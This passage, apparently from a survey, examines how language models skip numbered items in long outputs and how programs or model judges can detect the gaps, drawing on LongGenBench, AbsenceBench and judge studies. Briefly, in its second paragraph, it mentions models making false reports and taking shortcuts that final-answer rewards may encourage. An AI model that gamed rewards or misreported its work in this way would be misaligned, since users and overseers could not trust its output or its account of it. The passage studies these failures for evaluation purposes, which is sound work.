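Another approach is to give feedback on parts of a long text (stepwise feedback) instead of the whole. *LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on versions of Llama and Qwen already trained for long writing. On requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words, feedback on whole replies barely changed Llama's score for matching the requested length, from 80.80 to 81.07 out of 100, while stepwise feedback raised it to 88.25. The Qwen version went from 58.69 to 60.89 with whole-reply feedback and to 71.14 with stepwise feedback.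 The stepwise method also used written critiques and a different way of choosing examples, so finer feedback may not account for the whole gain. Ping and colleagues also used LongGenBench, which scores how fully a reply completes its required subtasks, but a completion rate alone doesn't show whether a reply skipped subtasks or stopped early.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an endpoint reward on skipping. That would require training two copies of the same model on the same sequences, rewarding one for reaching the end and the other for coverage, and counting the skips. Smyth and colleagues say that testing whether training pressure causes false reports was beyond the scope of their study. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that models used shortcuts on science questions. It conjectures that rewards for the final answer encourage these shortcuts, but leaves the controlled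 training experiment for later work.

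## How can a program find the missing items?

A program can find skipped items by comparing the item numbers in a reply with the numbers the user asked for. This takes a few lines of code and no language model. Leaving the model out is an advantage because, in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, models reviewing answer keys caught planted omissions much less often than planted wrong entries.

### The procedure

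1. Write down the required numbers before sending the request. For a forty-chapter novel, they are 1 to 40.
2. Read the headings in the reply and record their numbers in the order they appear.
3. Compare the two lists and note which required numbers are missing.
4. Calculate coverage, the complete prefix and the largest gap.
5. Check that each item has enough text under its heading, and that the text isn't a copy of another item's.

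A programmer has to determine the required numbers before checking the reply. If the numbers come from the reply itself, for example from a contents list at the top, a reply that leaves chapters 11 to 39 out of both the contents list and the text will look complete. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) gives a related reason why models omit items. Without a predefined skeleton, a model listing items has "no principled criterion" for telling whether the list is complete, even with unlimited room to write.

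In pseudocode, the procedure looks like this:

```
required = {1, 2, ..., N}        # fixed before sending the request
found    = numbers in the reply's headings, in order
present  = numbers in both found and required
missing  = required - present
if present is empty: report "no items found" and stop

coverage    = size(present) / N
prefix      = largest m such that 1, 2, ..., m are all present
largest_gap = longest run of consecutive numbers in missing
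end_reached = N is in present

skip       = some missing number lies between min(present)
             and max(present)
truncation = the finish reason is the output limit
early_stop = not end_reached and not truncation

for each item in present:
    stub = words under its heading < minimum
    copy = overlap with any earlier item > threshold
```

If *P* is the set of required numbers that are present and *M* the set that are missing, the three measures are

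$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|P|}{N},\qquad \text{prefix}=\max\{m:\{1,\dots,m\}\subseteq P\},\qquad \text{gap}=\max\{b-a+1:\{a,\dots,b\}\subseteq M\}$$

The prefix is 0 if item 1 is missing, and the largest gap is 0 if nothing is missing.

The table applies them to four replies to a request for forty chapters. An unfinished chapter counts as present here because it has a heading.

| | Skip | Early stop | Truncation | Skip and truncation |
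|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters in the reply | 1 to 10 and 40 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 9 and part of 10 | 1 to 10 and part of 40 |
| Finish reason | "stop" | "stop" | "length" | "length" |
| Coverage | 27.5% | 25% | 25% | 27.5% |
| Complete prefix | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Largest gap | 29 | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| End reached | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Missing numbers below the highest one present | 29 | 0 | 0 | 29 |

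None of the three measures separates the skip from the early stop very well. Coverage differs by only 2.5 percentage points, the prefix is the same, and the largest gap is bigger for the early stop. A program can identify a skip by finding a missing number with present numbers on both sides of it.

The rule doesn't depend on the reply reaching the end, although that is a useful hint. A model could jump from chapter 10 to chapter 38 and stop there. That reply contains both a skip and an early stop, so the program should set both flags.

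The order of the headings matters too. A reply with chapters 1 to 10, then 40, then 11 to 39 has full coverage and no gap, but the model still jumped ahead. Comparing sets would not reveal this, so the program also keeps the numbers in the order they appear.

### Stubs and copied items

The minimum length for an item depends on the request, and a strict minimum can give a confusing result. The ten chapters before the jump in the Lila story were about 75 tokens, or 55 words, each. If the request asked for 200 words per chapter and the minimum were 100, the program would classify those chapters as stubs, and they would add nothing to coverage. Reporting coverage twice, once for all headings and once for items with enough text, is clearer. For that story, the first figure would show the jump, and the second would show that the chapters were also short.

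Copying is harder to spot because nothing is missing from the outline. A model might write ten chapters properly and then repeat the text of chapter 10 under the next thirty headings. To detect this, a program can break each chapter into overlapping runs of five words and compare the resulting sets *A* and *B* for each pair of chapters:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Identical chapters score 1, and chapters written independently usually score close to 0. Forty chapters make 780 pairs and 500 chapters make 124,750, which a computer can still compare quickly. Setting the threshold takes some trial and error, because the descriptions of two office floors in a building plan may legitimately share a lot of wording.

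### How much can a few spot checks catch?

Reading headings takes a program almost no time, so it should check every number. Spot checks make sense for slower tests, such as having a person read a chapter. For these, the evaluator should pick numbers at random from the required list, not from the chapters in the reply, because a sample of written chapters can't include a missing one.

Suppose *g* of the *N* required items are missing and the evaluator checks *m* different ones. The chance that all the checks land on items that are present is

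$$P(\text{miss})=\binom{N-g}{m}\Big/\binom{N}{m}$$

If a program checks five of forty chapters at random, the chance that it overlooks a 29-chapter gap is $\binom{11}{5}/\binom{40}{5}=462/658{,}008$, or about 0.07%. If only one chapter is missing, the program finds it 12.5% of the time.

| Chapters missing out of 40 | Chance that five checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
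| 1 | 12.5% | 38 |
| 4 | 42.7% | 21 |
| 10 | 78.3% | 10 |
| 20 | 97.6% | 5 |
| 29 | 99.93% | 3 |

A handful of checks is therefore enough to find a jump like the one in the Lila story, but would rarely find a single missing item. Single omissions may well be common, since most of the skips in the picture-strip study missed just one panel. They are even harder to find in longer lists. If one item were missing out of 500, five checks would catch it only 1% of the time.

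### Giving particular items their own requirements

An item can have the right number in its heading but the wrong content. One way to test both is to give a specific position its own requirement, such as an art gallery on floor 11 of a building. If the model never writes floor 11, it can't meet the requirement.

The requirement has to name the position it applies to. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "a paragraph in French somewhere" with "section 2.1 in French". A document could satisfy the first with half its sections missing. Empty text should also fail the requirement. A ban on exclamation marks in chapter 23 would be a poor choice, because a program could easily count a missing chapter as obeying it.

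The most developed test of this kind is LongGenBench, which Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025) designed for very long outputs. They released a preprint in 2024 and presented the final version at a conference in 2025. They tested only models from 2024 or earlier.

The benchmark asks for four kinds of document, each in two lengths:

| Document | Short version (about 16,000 tokens) | Long version (about 32,000 tokens) |
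|---|---|---|
| Diary | An entry for each week of a year | An entry for each day |
| Restaurant menus | A menu for each week of a year | A menu for each day |
| Skyscraper | 100 floors | 300 or 361 floors (the paper gives both) |
| City plan | 100 blocks in a 10 × 10 grid | 361 blocks in a 19 × 19 grid |

Each prompt adds three kinds of instruction at random positions. These come from a printed skyscraper example:

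- A single instruction applies to one item, such as a small art gallery on floor 11.
- A range instruction applies to consecutive items, such as a company's headquarters on floors 32 to 39.
- A periodic instruction applies at regular intervals, such as a sky garden every 15 floors from floor 30.

Each prompt has five single instructions, one range instruction and one periodic instruction. In the skyscraper example, the range instruction covers eight floors and the periodic instruction, for a sky garden, covers five. With the five single instructions, that makes 18 requirements on at most 18 of the 100 floors. The rest of the prompt, including the ban on omissions and the end marker, resembles the prompts in VOLTBench.

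To score a reply, the researchers split it into items, matched the items to the requirements, and had a language model answer yes or no on whether each matched item met its requirement. They then calculated three scores:

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\text{items written}}{\text{items required}}$$

$$\text{STIC-1}=\frac{\text{requirements met}}{\text{requirements on items written}},\qquad \text{STIC-2}=\frac{\text{requirements met}}{\text{all requirements}}$$

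CR stands for completion rate, which equals coverage when the program counts each item once. STIC stands for "specific task instruction completion".

The paper explains the difference with a three-floor building. Floor 1 must have a coffee shop and a reception desk, and every floor must have a washroom, which makes five requirements. The model writes only two floors, so its completion rate is 2/3. It gives floor 1 a coffee shop and a washroom, and floor 2 a washroom. Those two floors have four requirements and the model met three, so STIC-1 is 3/4. STIC-2 also includes the washroom requirement for the missing third floor, so it is 3/5.

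The two instruction scores are linked by the share of requirements that fall on items the model wrote:

$$\text{STIC-2}=\text{STIC-1}\times\frac{\text{requirements on items written}}{\text{all requirements}}$$

In the example, this is 3/4 × 4/5 = 3/5. STIC-1 leaves missing items out of its denominator, so it can rise as a model writes less.

### What LongGenBench found

In the final paper, the researchers could not run the long version on the two OpenAI models because those models had 16,000-token output limits.

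| Model | Short: CR | Short: STIC-1 | Short: STIC-2 | Long: CR | Long: STIC-1 | Long: STIC-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.0% | 34.8% | 33.4% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 42.9% | 24.4% | – | – | – |
| Qwen2-72B | 94.3% | 29.7% | 27.1% | 66.2% | 34.4% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 93.5% | 23.4% | 22.0% | 77.6% | 28.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.0% | 23.3% | 13.5% | 40.0% | 31.7% | 12.6% |
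| LongWriter-8B | 46.0% | 32.6% | 14.2% | 34.5% | 36.3% | 10.8% |
| Phi-3.5-8x7B | 26.9% | 46.4% | 11.3% | 7.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% |

The choice of denominator changes which model scores higher. GPT-4o scores higher than GPT-4o mini on STIC-1 but lower on STIC-2, because GPT-4o left out about a third of the items. Phi-3.5 has the highest STIC-1 in the long version, although it wrote only 7.4% of what the prompt required.

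Models did best on single instructions, slightly worse on range instructions, and much worse on periodic instructions. Their accuracy also fell as the text grew, especially beyond about 4,000 tokens. About 45% of the long outputs had significant repetition, so checking for copied items is worthwhile.

The completion rates in LongGenBench conflict with the claim by He and colleagues that all models fail when asked for more than 50 sections. Every short task in LongGenBench has at least 52 items, and GPT-4o mini wrote 97% of them on average. In VOLTBench's story task, the same model averaged 7 sections out of 100. Llama 3.1-8B completed 93.5% in LongGenBench but only about four sections out of 100 in VOLTBench. The tasks differ, and Wu and colleagues also began each answer with text chosen to keep the model on topic and prevent refusals, which may have helped. A model's completion rate on one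 set of prompts appears to be a poor guide to its rate on another.

Like VOLTBench's section counts, these completion rates don't separate skips from early stops. Wu and colleagues say that Qwen2-7B typically stops early, at around floor 60, but they don't give this breakdown for every model.

LongGenBench describes a failure close to skipping, in which some models wrote only the items that had specific instructions and neglected the others. The method has a weakness here because the prompt reveals which items the evaluator will check. A model that wrote only the 18 special floors of the skyscraper, all correctly, would score 100% on both STIC-1 and STIC-2. Only its completion rate of 18% would show that the other 82 floors were missing.

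The paper's overall score multiplies CR by STIC-2, which would lower that model's score to 18%. But the product penalises ordinary omissions twice. If a model wrote 27.5% of the items perfectly and the requirements were spread evenly, its STIC-2 would already be 27.5%, and multiplying by CR would lower the overall score to 7.6%.

A failed requirement is also poor evidence that an item is missing. Based on GPT-4o mini's two STIC scores, about 96% of the requirements applied to items the model had written, yet it failed two-thirds of all requirements. Only about one failure in seventeen involved a missing item. In the others, the floor existed but had the wrong contents.

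Scores that depend on a judge are also less stable than a count of items. In their 2024 preprint, Wu and colleagues reported the same completion rate for GPT-4o mini as in the other version of the paper, 97.0%, but a STIC-2 of 27.9% instead of 33.4%. The judge's prompt changed between versions from asking for only a yes or no to asking for an analysis first, which may explain the difference.

### Letters, keywords and themes in VOLTBench

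The requirements that He and colleagues set for randomly chosen sections are a first letter, a keyword and a theme. A program can check the letter and the keyword exactly. The keyword is the better test, because a section might begin with the right letter by chance. A person or a language model has to judge whether a section follows its theme.

The number of chosen sections grows with the length of the task, from 1 in a 5-section task to 20 in a 100-section task and 100 in a 500-section task. Most models met the requirements on the shorter tasks but did much worse on the longer ones. At 500 sections, no model got more than 40 of the 100 chosen sections right, and Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B got fewer right than they had at 200 sections. LongWriter-8B failed at every length.

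He and colleagues conclude that current models have a "profound inability" to track instructions deep within a long text, but early stopping could explain much of the result. In the 100-section story test, seven of the nine models averaged fewer than 21 sections. A model that was asked for 500 sections but stopped after writing the first 20 perfectly would reach only about four of the 100 sections with requirements. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to report how many of the sections with requirements each model wrote at all, as the STIC denominators do.

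### Newer models with an outline

Current models do far better when the prompt lists every section. Goldstein and colleagues at AI21 Labs tested 17 models in October 2026 on documents with a detailed outline. Each requirement applied to one section, and they scored it using only that section's text. Following the outline counted for 10% of the score, and the other requirements counted for 90%.

GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1, Kimi K3 0.95, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano 0.59. A missing section should fail nearly all its requirements, so if the requirements were spread evenly across sections, GPT-5.5 could have left out at most about 4% of the sections.

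These results help balance those from the older benchmarks, but this task makes skipping easier to avoid. The outline gives the model each heading to copy, so the model doesn't have to work out which of a hundred numbers comes next. A model that scores high here could still skip chapters when asked for 100 of them without an outline.

Requirements can also affect the sections around them. When Goldstein and colleagues added requirements elsewhere in the document, GPT-5 nano's score on a given section fell by an average of 5.5% per step, while the leading models' scores fell by between 0.4% and 1.5%. To measure how often a model skips items, an evaluator should therefore run the request both with and without the requirements.

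### When the program is wrong

A program that looks for headings can report items as missing when they are there. Several causes are easy to anticipate:

- The model may merge items. A heading such as "Floors 12 to 15: offices" covers four required numbers, but a simple program records only floor 12. If the request asked for each floor separately, the reply doesn't comply, but it has disclosed what it did. It is best to count merged items on their own.
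- The numbering may restart. In a novel with four parts of ten chapters each, the program finds chapters 1 to 10 four times and reports 30 missing. Repeated numbers with different text beneath them are the warning sign.
- The headings may change form, from "Chapter 10" to "Chapter Eleven", "XI" or "Ch 11".

The Lila story is an example of the last problem. He and colleagues' prompts put the separator "#*#" before the first heading. In the story as they print it, only the title has the separator, not the chapters. A program that split the text only at separators would find no chapters and report coverage of 0% instead of 27.5%.

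Formatting can also make a program miss items that are present. Models often put text between two rows of backticks, known as a code fence, and sometimes wrap the whole reply in one. If the reply also contains a fenced example, the inner fence can close the outer one early, and a program that reads only the text inside the outer fence will lose every item after that point. Lee and Kang found that 38.0% of replies in their main test had the right content but faulty fences. Their prompts were designed to provoke the problem, so the rate for ordinary novels should be far lower. A program can avoid the problem by searching the raw text for headings.

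A program can also count a skipped item as present, which is worse than a false alarm because it hides the skip. If the program searches the whole reply for "Chapter 23", it may find the phrase in a table of contents or in a sentence that refers back to that chapter. It should accept only headings at the start of a line. Entries in a contents list may also start a line, but the test for stubs will catch most of them.

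A program can quickly find false alarms by measuring the text between the headings on either side of a gap. In a real jump from chapter 10 to chapter 40, that text is about one chapter long. If it is much longer than that, the program has probably failed to recognise the headings in between, and a person should check the text.

### Sequences without numbers

Some sequences are not numbered but still have items that a program can recognise, such as the dates in a diary or the names or values in a list drawn from a document. The programmer can use these as the required set.

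*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) checks bullet lists for missing items. Two small models had to read passages of about 10,000 tokens and list between one and ten records, each with a city and a score, followed by the number of records. A list passed only if every expected record appeared exactly once and in the right order, the count was correct and matched the list, and the output had not been cut off. Checking the count alone would be weak, since a model could list eight records and still write "10". Qwen3-8B passed 297 of 300 tests and Gemma-4-E4B passed 229.

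If the program knows the exact sequence, it should line up the two versions before comparing them. Suppose the correct answer has 40 different steps and the model leaves out only step 11. Comparing the steps position by position gives 10 matches out of 40, the same score as if the model had stopped after step 10, because every later step is one place too early. File-comparison tools solve this by finding the longest sequence of steps that appears in both versions in the same order. Here, they would find 39 matching steps and one omission.

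Requiring a particular item at a fixed position can reveal a counting error, but not where it happened. In the dictionary task from Xiao and colleagues, for example, the target entry appears one position early if the model writes one entry too few before it. Mistakes after the target don't affect its position, so the task has a separate score for length. DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall score on the task, 60.14 out of 100.

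If the items have no numbers, dates or expected contents, a program can only count them. If a user asks for forty untitled poems and gets eleven, coverage is 27.5%, but nobody can say which poems are missing. The distinction between a skip and an early stop doesn't apply to such a list.

### What to report

One run of a prompt can show that a model sometimes skips, but not how often. Finding no skips in a few runs is also weak evidence that they are rare. A Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, gives an upper limit for the skip rate. If *n* independent runs contain no skips, the upper end of the 95% interval is

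$$\frac{1.96^2}{n+1.96^2}$$

| Runs without a skip | Upper limit for the skip rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.3% |

The five runs per prompt that He and colleagues give would therefore be far too few to rule out skipping on that prompt. A test also needs different prompts, because repeated runs of one prompt don't show how the model handles another. Goldstein and colleagues ran each prompt eight times, averaged the results for each prompt, and calculated intervals across prompts.

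An evaluator should also test several lengths, since the drop from one to the next can be steep. For each length, a useful report would include:

- the number of runs, and how many contained every item
- separate counts of skips, early stops, truncations, repetition loops and disclosed abbreviations, with a note of how many runs had more than one
- coverage, complete prefix and largest gap for each run, as well as their averages
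- the numbers of stubs, copies and merged items
- the model version, date, prompt, output limit and sampling settings.

The individual results matter because averages can hide a skip. Nine complete forty-chapter novels and one with only chapters 1 to 10 and 40 average 92.75% coverage. Ten novels that each stop after chapter 37 average 92.5%, with no skips.

Researchers should also say which runs an average leaves out. Wu and colleagues averaged output length only over attempts that completed at least 80% of the items. GPT-4o averaged 9,055 words and GPT-4o mini 8,940, so the lengths don't show that GPT-4o left out about a third of the items overall. Lee and Kang exclude replies that hit the token limit but report how many there were, so readers can judge the effect of excluding them.

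Failure categories also need careful reading. Xiao and colleagues examined 1,400 outputs from Qwen3-32B and sorted the failures into eight types. The largest was "selective instruction execution", with 375 cases, and another 172 were "stepwise deviation". A skipped step could plausibly fall under either, and neither count shows how many steps were skipped. The percentages are shares of the 1,233 failures in the table, not of the 1,400 outputs, so a reader can't use them directly as failure rates.

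## Can a language model acting as judge notice the gap?

Many evaluators already use a language model to grade each reply, so it would be convenient if that judge also noticed skipped items. Asking it to grade quality isn't enough, because VOLTBench's judge gave high scores to replies that were almost entirely missing. The evaluator could instead ask whether anything is missing. Three studies suggest that models often answer that question badly, and two of them suggest a better way to ask it. None of the three used a long document with a block of numbered items missing, so their results may not fully apply to skips.

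### Finding missing lines with the original at hand

The task is simplest when the model can compare the text with a complete original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy that lacked about 10% of its elements, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, code changes and sequences of numbers, and the average prompt was only about 5,000 tokens.

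Of the three, the number sequences are most like numbered chapters. Each began at a random number below 10,000 and used steps of 1, 4, 7 or 13, in ascending, descending or random order. The prompt gave the full sequence, then a student's recitation of it, and asked which numbers the student had missed.

The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of listed elements that really were missing) with recall *R* (the share of missing elements that the model listed):

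$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives some of the scores as percentages. Two models could be run with or without long reasoning before answering, and the table shows their scores with reasoning on.

| Model | Number sequences | Poems | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.0 | 72.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.4 | 87.3 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 54.3 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.1 | 38.4 | 39.4 |
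| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.5 | 38.7 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.5 | 26.1 | 24.6 |

Qwen3-235B's F1 of 18.5% on number sequences is about what a model would get without looking for gaps. A model that copied out the whole original would have 100% recall and 10% precision, for an F1 of 18.2%. A simple program could solve all of these tasks perfectly.

Reasoning helped the two best models on number sequences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 91.4 to 96.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 85.2 to 95.4. Across all three kinds of document, the gain was 7.9%, and reasoning used about 8,000 extra tokens per answer.

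Models found added text much more easily than missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines about Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, three models scored about 99.5 on poems and between 86.2 and 97.1 on code. On average, the same models scored 56.9 points lower on omissions. The comparison is a little unfair, because a line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem even to someone who hasn't seen the original. Adding lines in the poem's own style would have been a fairer comparison.

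All of these models are from 2025 or earlier. In June 2026, the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the top of its ranking. Current models may do better, since two older ones already scored above 95 on number sequences, but we can't confirm this from the ranking.

### Why a gap might be hard to see

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from how attention works. An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from each token it can look back on. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its token gets. If $q_t$ is the query at position *t*, $k_j$ the key of token *j* and *d* the length of these vectors, the weight is

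$$A_{t,j}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{i\le t}e^{q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Attention sums only over tokens in the text, so a head can match the keys of an extra line but not those of a deleted one. When no key matches well, the head still spreads its weight over the tokens that are present.

To test this, the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder, either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underlines. Scores rose by a relative 35.7% on average across three models and both placeholders. The words raised scores more (41.9%) than the underlines did (29.4%). On number sequences, the words raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 45.0 to 59.2 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 58.7 to 78.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had less room to improve, went from 91.4 to 97.7.

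The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. A placeholder gives an attention head something to attend to, but it also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would help any reader. Fu and colleagues call the hypothesis an initial one. It also can't be a complete explanation, because the deleted line is still in the original, where a head can attend to it and check the copy for its counterpart.

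In another test, Fu and colleagues varied the share of deleted elements from none to half. Models did worse when fewer elements were missing. The researchers think this is because heavy deletion leaves long unbroken gaps, and once a model finds the start of a gap, it can recite the original until it reaches a line that is still there. Part of the trend may come from the scoring, because copying out the whole original earns an F1 of 18% when a tenth of it is missing and 67% when half is.

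### Judges reading medical notes

Somebody checking a new text rarely has a finished original to compare it with. Fox, Markham and colleagues tested judges in this harder situation in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026). Some doctors use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The judge received a consultation transcript and a note, and had to find problems in the note. The researchers work for a company that sells evaluation tools, and one of the methods they recommend is their own.

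The researchers built pairs of notes. One note in each pair contained every item on a checked list of facts from the transcript, and the other was the same except for a single error. The error was a missing fact in 293 pairs and a fact the researchers had added or altered in 202.

Eight judge designs came from three choices:

- checking only that the transcript supported the note, or also checking that nothing important was missing
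- answering yes or no, or giving a score from 0 to 10
- asking once, or asking eight times and combining the answers.

The first measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below the complete one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.50. The eight designs got 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. Telling the judge to look for missing information raised discrimination on missing facts by an average of 0.05.

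A judge in real use sees one note at a time, so the more important measures are how often it flags a note with an omission and how often it wrongly flags a complete one. The table compares two of the eight designs with the two methods that worked.

| Method | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
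| Separate steps that list the facts and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One call that lists the facts and checks each one | 36.9% | 6.2% |

In the first two designs, the judge had instructions to check for missing information. The yes-or-no design caught more omissions than either working method, but it also flagged nearly a third of the complete notes, so its flags are very weak evidence of an omission.

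Changing the prompt's wording had mixed results. One judge that the company already used had a line in its prompt stating that omissions were not errors. Deleting the line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The judge wrongly flagged 12.1% of complete notes with each of the three prompts.

Most of these results come from one family of GPT models with reasoning switched off. A Gemini judge showed the same weakness in the paired test, but with one of the ordinary prompts it flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and under 4% of the complete ones. How badly an ordinary prompt works therefore depends on the model.

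### Listing the facts and checking each one

The third method in the table, which the researchers call a pipeline, works in four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts.
2. Another step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. The judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. The note gets a flag if any critical fact is absent.

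The fourth method puts a similar procedure into one prompt. An automatic search for better judge prompts produced the instruction to list the facts first. The prompt worked only when the model had room to reason. In a smaller test without that room, the best setting caught 10.3% of omissions and wrongly flagged 9.6% of complete notes. The single call cost about a tenth as much as the pipeline, which cost about $0.45 per note, but it returned only a score, while the pipeline named the missing fact.

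To find out which part of the procedure helped, Fox and colleagues compared three versions on the same 151 pairs. A plain judge had a paired discrimination of 0.570 on omissions. When they added the list of facts to its prompt but still asked for one overall score, it reached 0.634. A judge that marked each fact as present or absent reached 0.786. The list accounted for about a third of the improvement, and marking facts separately accounted for the rest. Giving the plain judge a large reasoning budget raised its discrimination only to 0.670.

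Averaging the separate verdicts also makes an omission harder to detect, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. In the smaller test, flagging any note judged to lack a critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while averaging the same verdicts caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

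Even the better method missed almost two-thirds of the omissions. The false-alarm rates were measured on only 112 complete notes, and the researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results. The pipeline also resembles the way they built the test, which could inflate its score, although a cruder fact-by-fact method with different prompts did about as well in the paired comparison.

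The rates changed a lot on real notes from commercial products. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of notes with a known omission and 22.4% of those without a known problem, while the single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the flags on notes without a known problem may be correct, since notes that passed an earlier review could still have gaps. Anyone using such a judge would need to reset its threshold for their own documents.

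### Judging members and listing them

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* helps explain why a separate question for each fact works better. In the study, models received 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". They listed every word that fitted the rule in one version of the task, and answered yes or no about each word in the other. A program worked out the correct answers, and the table shows F1 for both versions, this time on a scale from 0 to 1.

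| Model | Listing the words | Judging each word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 0.96 | 1.00 |

All the candidate words were in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall anything. The difference is in what they had to produce. To judge a word, a model makes one decision about it. To write a list, it has to choose each entry and also decide when the list is finished. The paper writes the probability of a list $e_1,\dots,e_k$ as

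$$P(\text{list})=P(\text{stop}\mid e_1,\dots,e_k)\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(e_i\mid e_1,\dots,e_{i-1})$$

where every term also depends on the prompt. If the model stops too soon, it leaves out every remaining member at once.

The researchers then asked for a form with a checkbox for each of the 15 words, so the model no longer had to decide when to stop or pick out words to copy. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.30 for the 3B model, from 0.34 to 0.36 for the 7B model and from 0.40 to 0.53 for the 14B model. These gains closed between 7% and 36% of the gap to each model's score when it judged words separately. Stopping and copying are therefore part of the problem, but most of it remains when the model judges all the words in one pass.

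Stopping too soon wasn't every model's usual error. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction tuning, wrote an average of 8.5 words per list, while the correct lists averaged 4.9. It left out correct words and added wrong ones.

Reasoning closed the gap for GPT-5.1 and nearly closed it for Claude Opus 4.8, probably because it let them apply the rule word by word before writing the list. Reasoning was less reliable when there was no simple rule to apply. When the task was to write tests that accept every correct version of a program, it cut Opus's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 but didn't help GPT-5.1.

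### Reviewers find extra entries more easily

The same paper tested models as reviewers. Each review started from a list of words with a given meaning. The researchers left some lists correct, added two wrong words to others, and removed two correct words from the rest. The reviewer could propose removals and additions.

Qwen2.5-7B caught 70.6% of the planted extras but only 10.0% of the planted omissions. The 14B model caught 86.0% of the extras and 14.8% of the omissions. The 72B model caught 37.5% of the omissions, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each correct list, so some of the omissions it caught were probably lucky guesses.

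This last problem matters for any judge that is eager to find fault. GPT-5.1 looked almost even-handed when it reviewed lists based on simple rules, with all 15 candidate words in view. But it also proposed changes to many lists that had nothing wrong with them:

| | Extra entries | Missing entries |
|---|---|---|
| Caught when the researchers had planted them | 94.3% | 63.6% |
| Same kind of change proposed for a correct list | 64.0% | 54.4% |
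| Difference | 30.3 points | 9.2 points |

The 95% interval for the 9.2-point difference runs from −1.3 to 19.7, so the judge may have been no more likely to report omissions in incomplete lists than in complete ones. On the word-meaning lists, the difference for omissions was −27.3 points. Testing this judge only on incomplete lists would have made it look quite good.

The paper also explains why some omissions are hard for any reviewer, human or machine, to notice. A reviewer can see and question a wrong entry, but has to think of a missing entry to find it. Even a perfect judge of individual entries can't be sure a list is complete if it can check only some of the possible entries and doesn't know how many there should be. If it knew the right number, it could tell that something was missing but not identify the missing entries.

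### Would a judge notice 29 missing chapters?

A request for forty numbered chapters gives the judge information those reviewers lacked: how many items there should be and what each one is called. The judge therefore doesn't have to think of candidates for what is missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* lists reviews with a known count or a checklist among the conditions it didn't test, and those conditions are the closest to this case.

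A jump from chapter 10 to chapter 40 also gives the judge text to attend to, because the consecutive headings "Chapter 10" and "Chapter 40" reveal the gap. When a medical note omits an allergy, nothing in the note shows that it is missing.

The size of the gap probably also makes it easier to notice. A single block of 29 of the 40 chapters, or 72.5%, is missing. The AbsenceBench results suggest that large unbroken gaps are easier to identify than small scattered ones, although the benchmark tested omissions of no more than 50%.

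Other differences make missing chapters harder to notice. In AbsenceBench the numbers were on consecutive lines, with the full sequence in the same prompt. In a novel, hundreds or thousands of words separate the headings, and a judge reading for plot may pay them little attention. The Lila story also reads like a finished book. A single missing chapter out of 500 would be a much smaller gap.

A current model will probably notice a 29-chapter gap if asked directly about the chapter numbers. It is much less certain to notice the gap when asked for a general opinion of the novel, or to find one missing chapter in a long book. These are inferences from other tasks, and none of the three studies measured either case.

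Most of these advantages disappear if the items have no numbers. Suppose the user supplies an outline of forty events and asks for a continuous story that includes them all. A reply that leaves out events 11 to 39 may have no visible break, and finding the gap is then much more like checking a medical note against a transcript.

### Asking about one item at a time

"Is anything missing?" asks the judge to think of the items, look for each one and decide when it has looked enough. An evaluator can take over the first and last of these jobs by writing down the required items in advance and asking about each in turn. For forty chapters, a program would send the following prompt forty times, changing only the chapter number:

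```
Check whether one required chapter is present in the document below.

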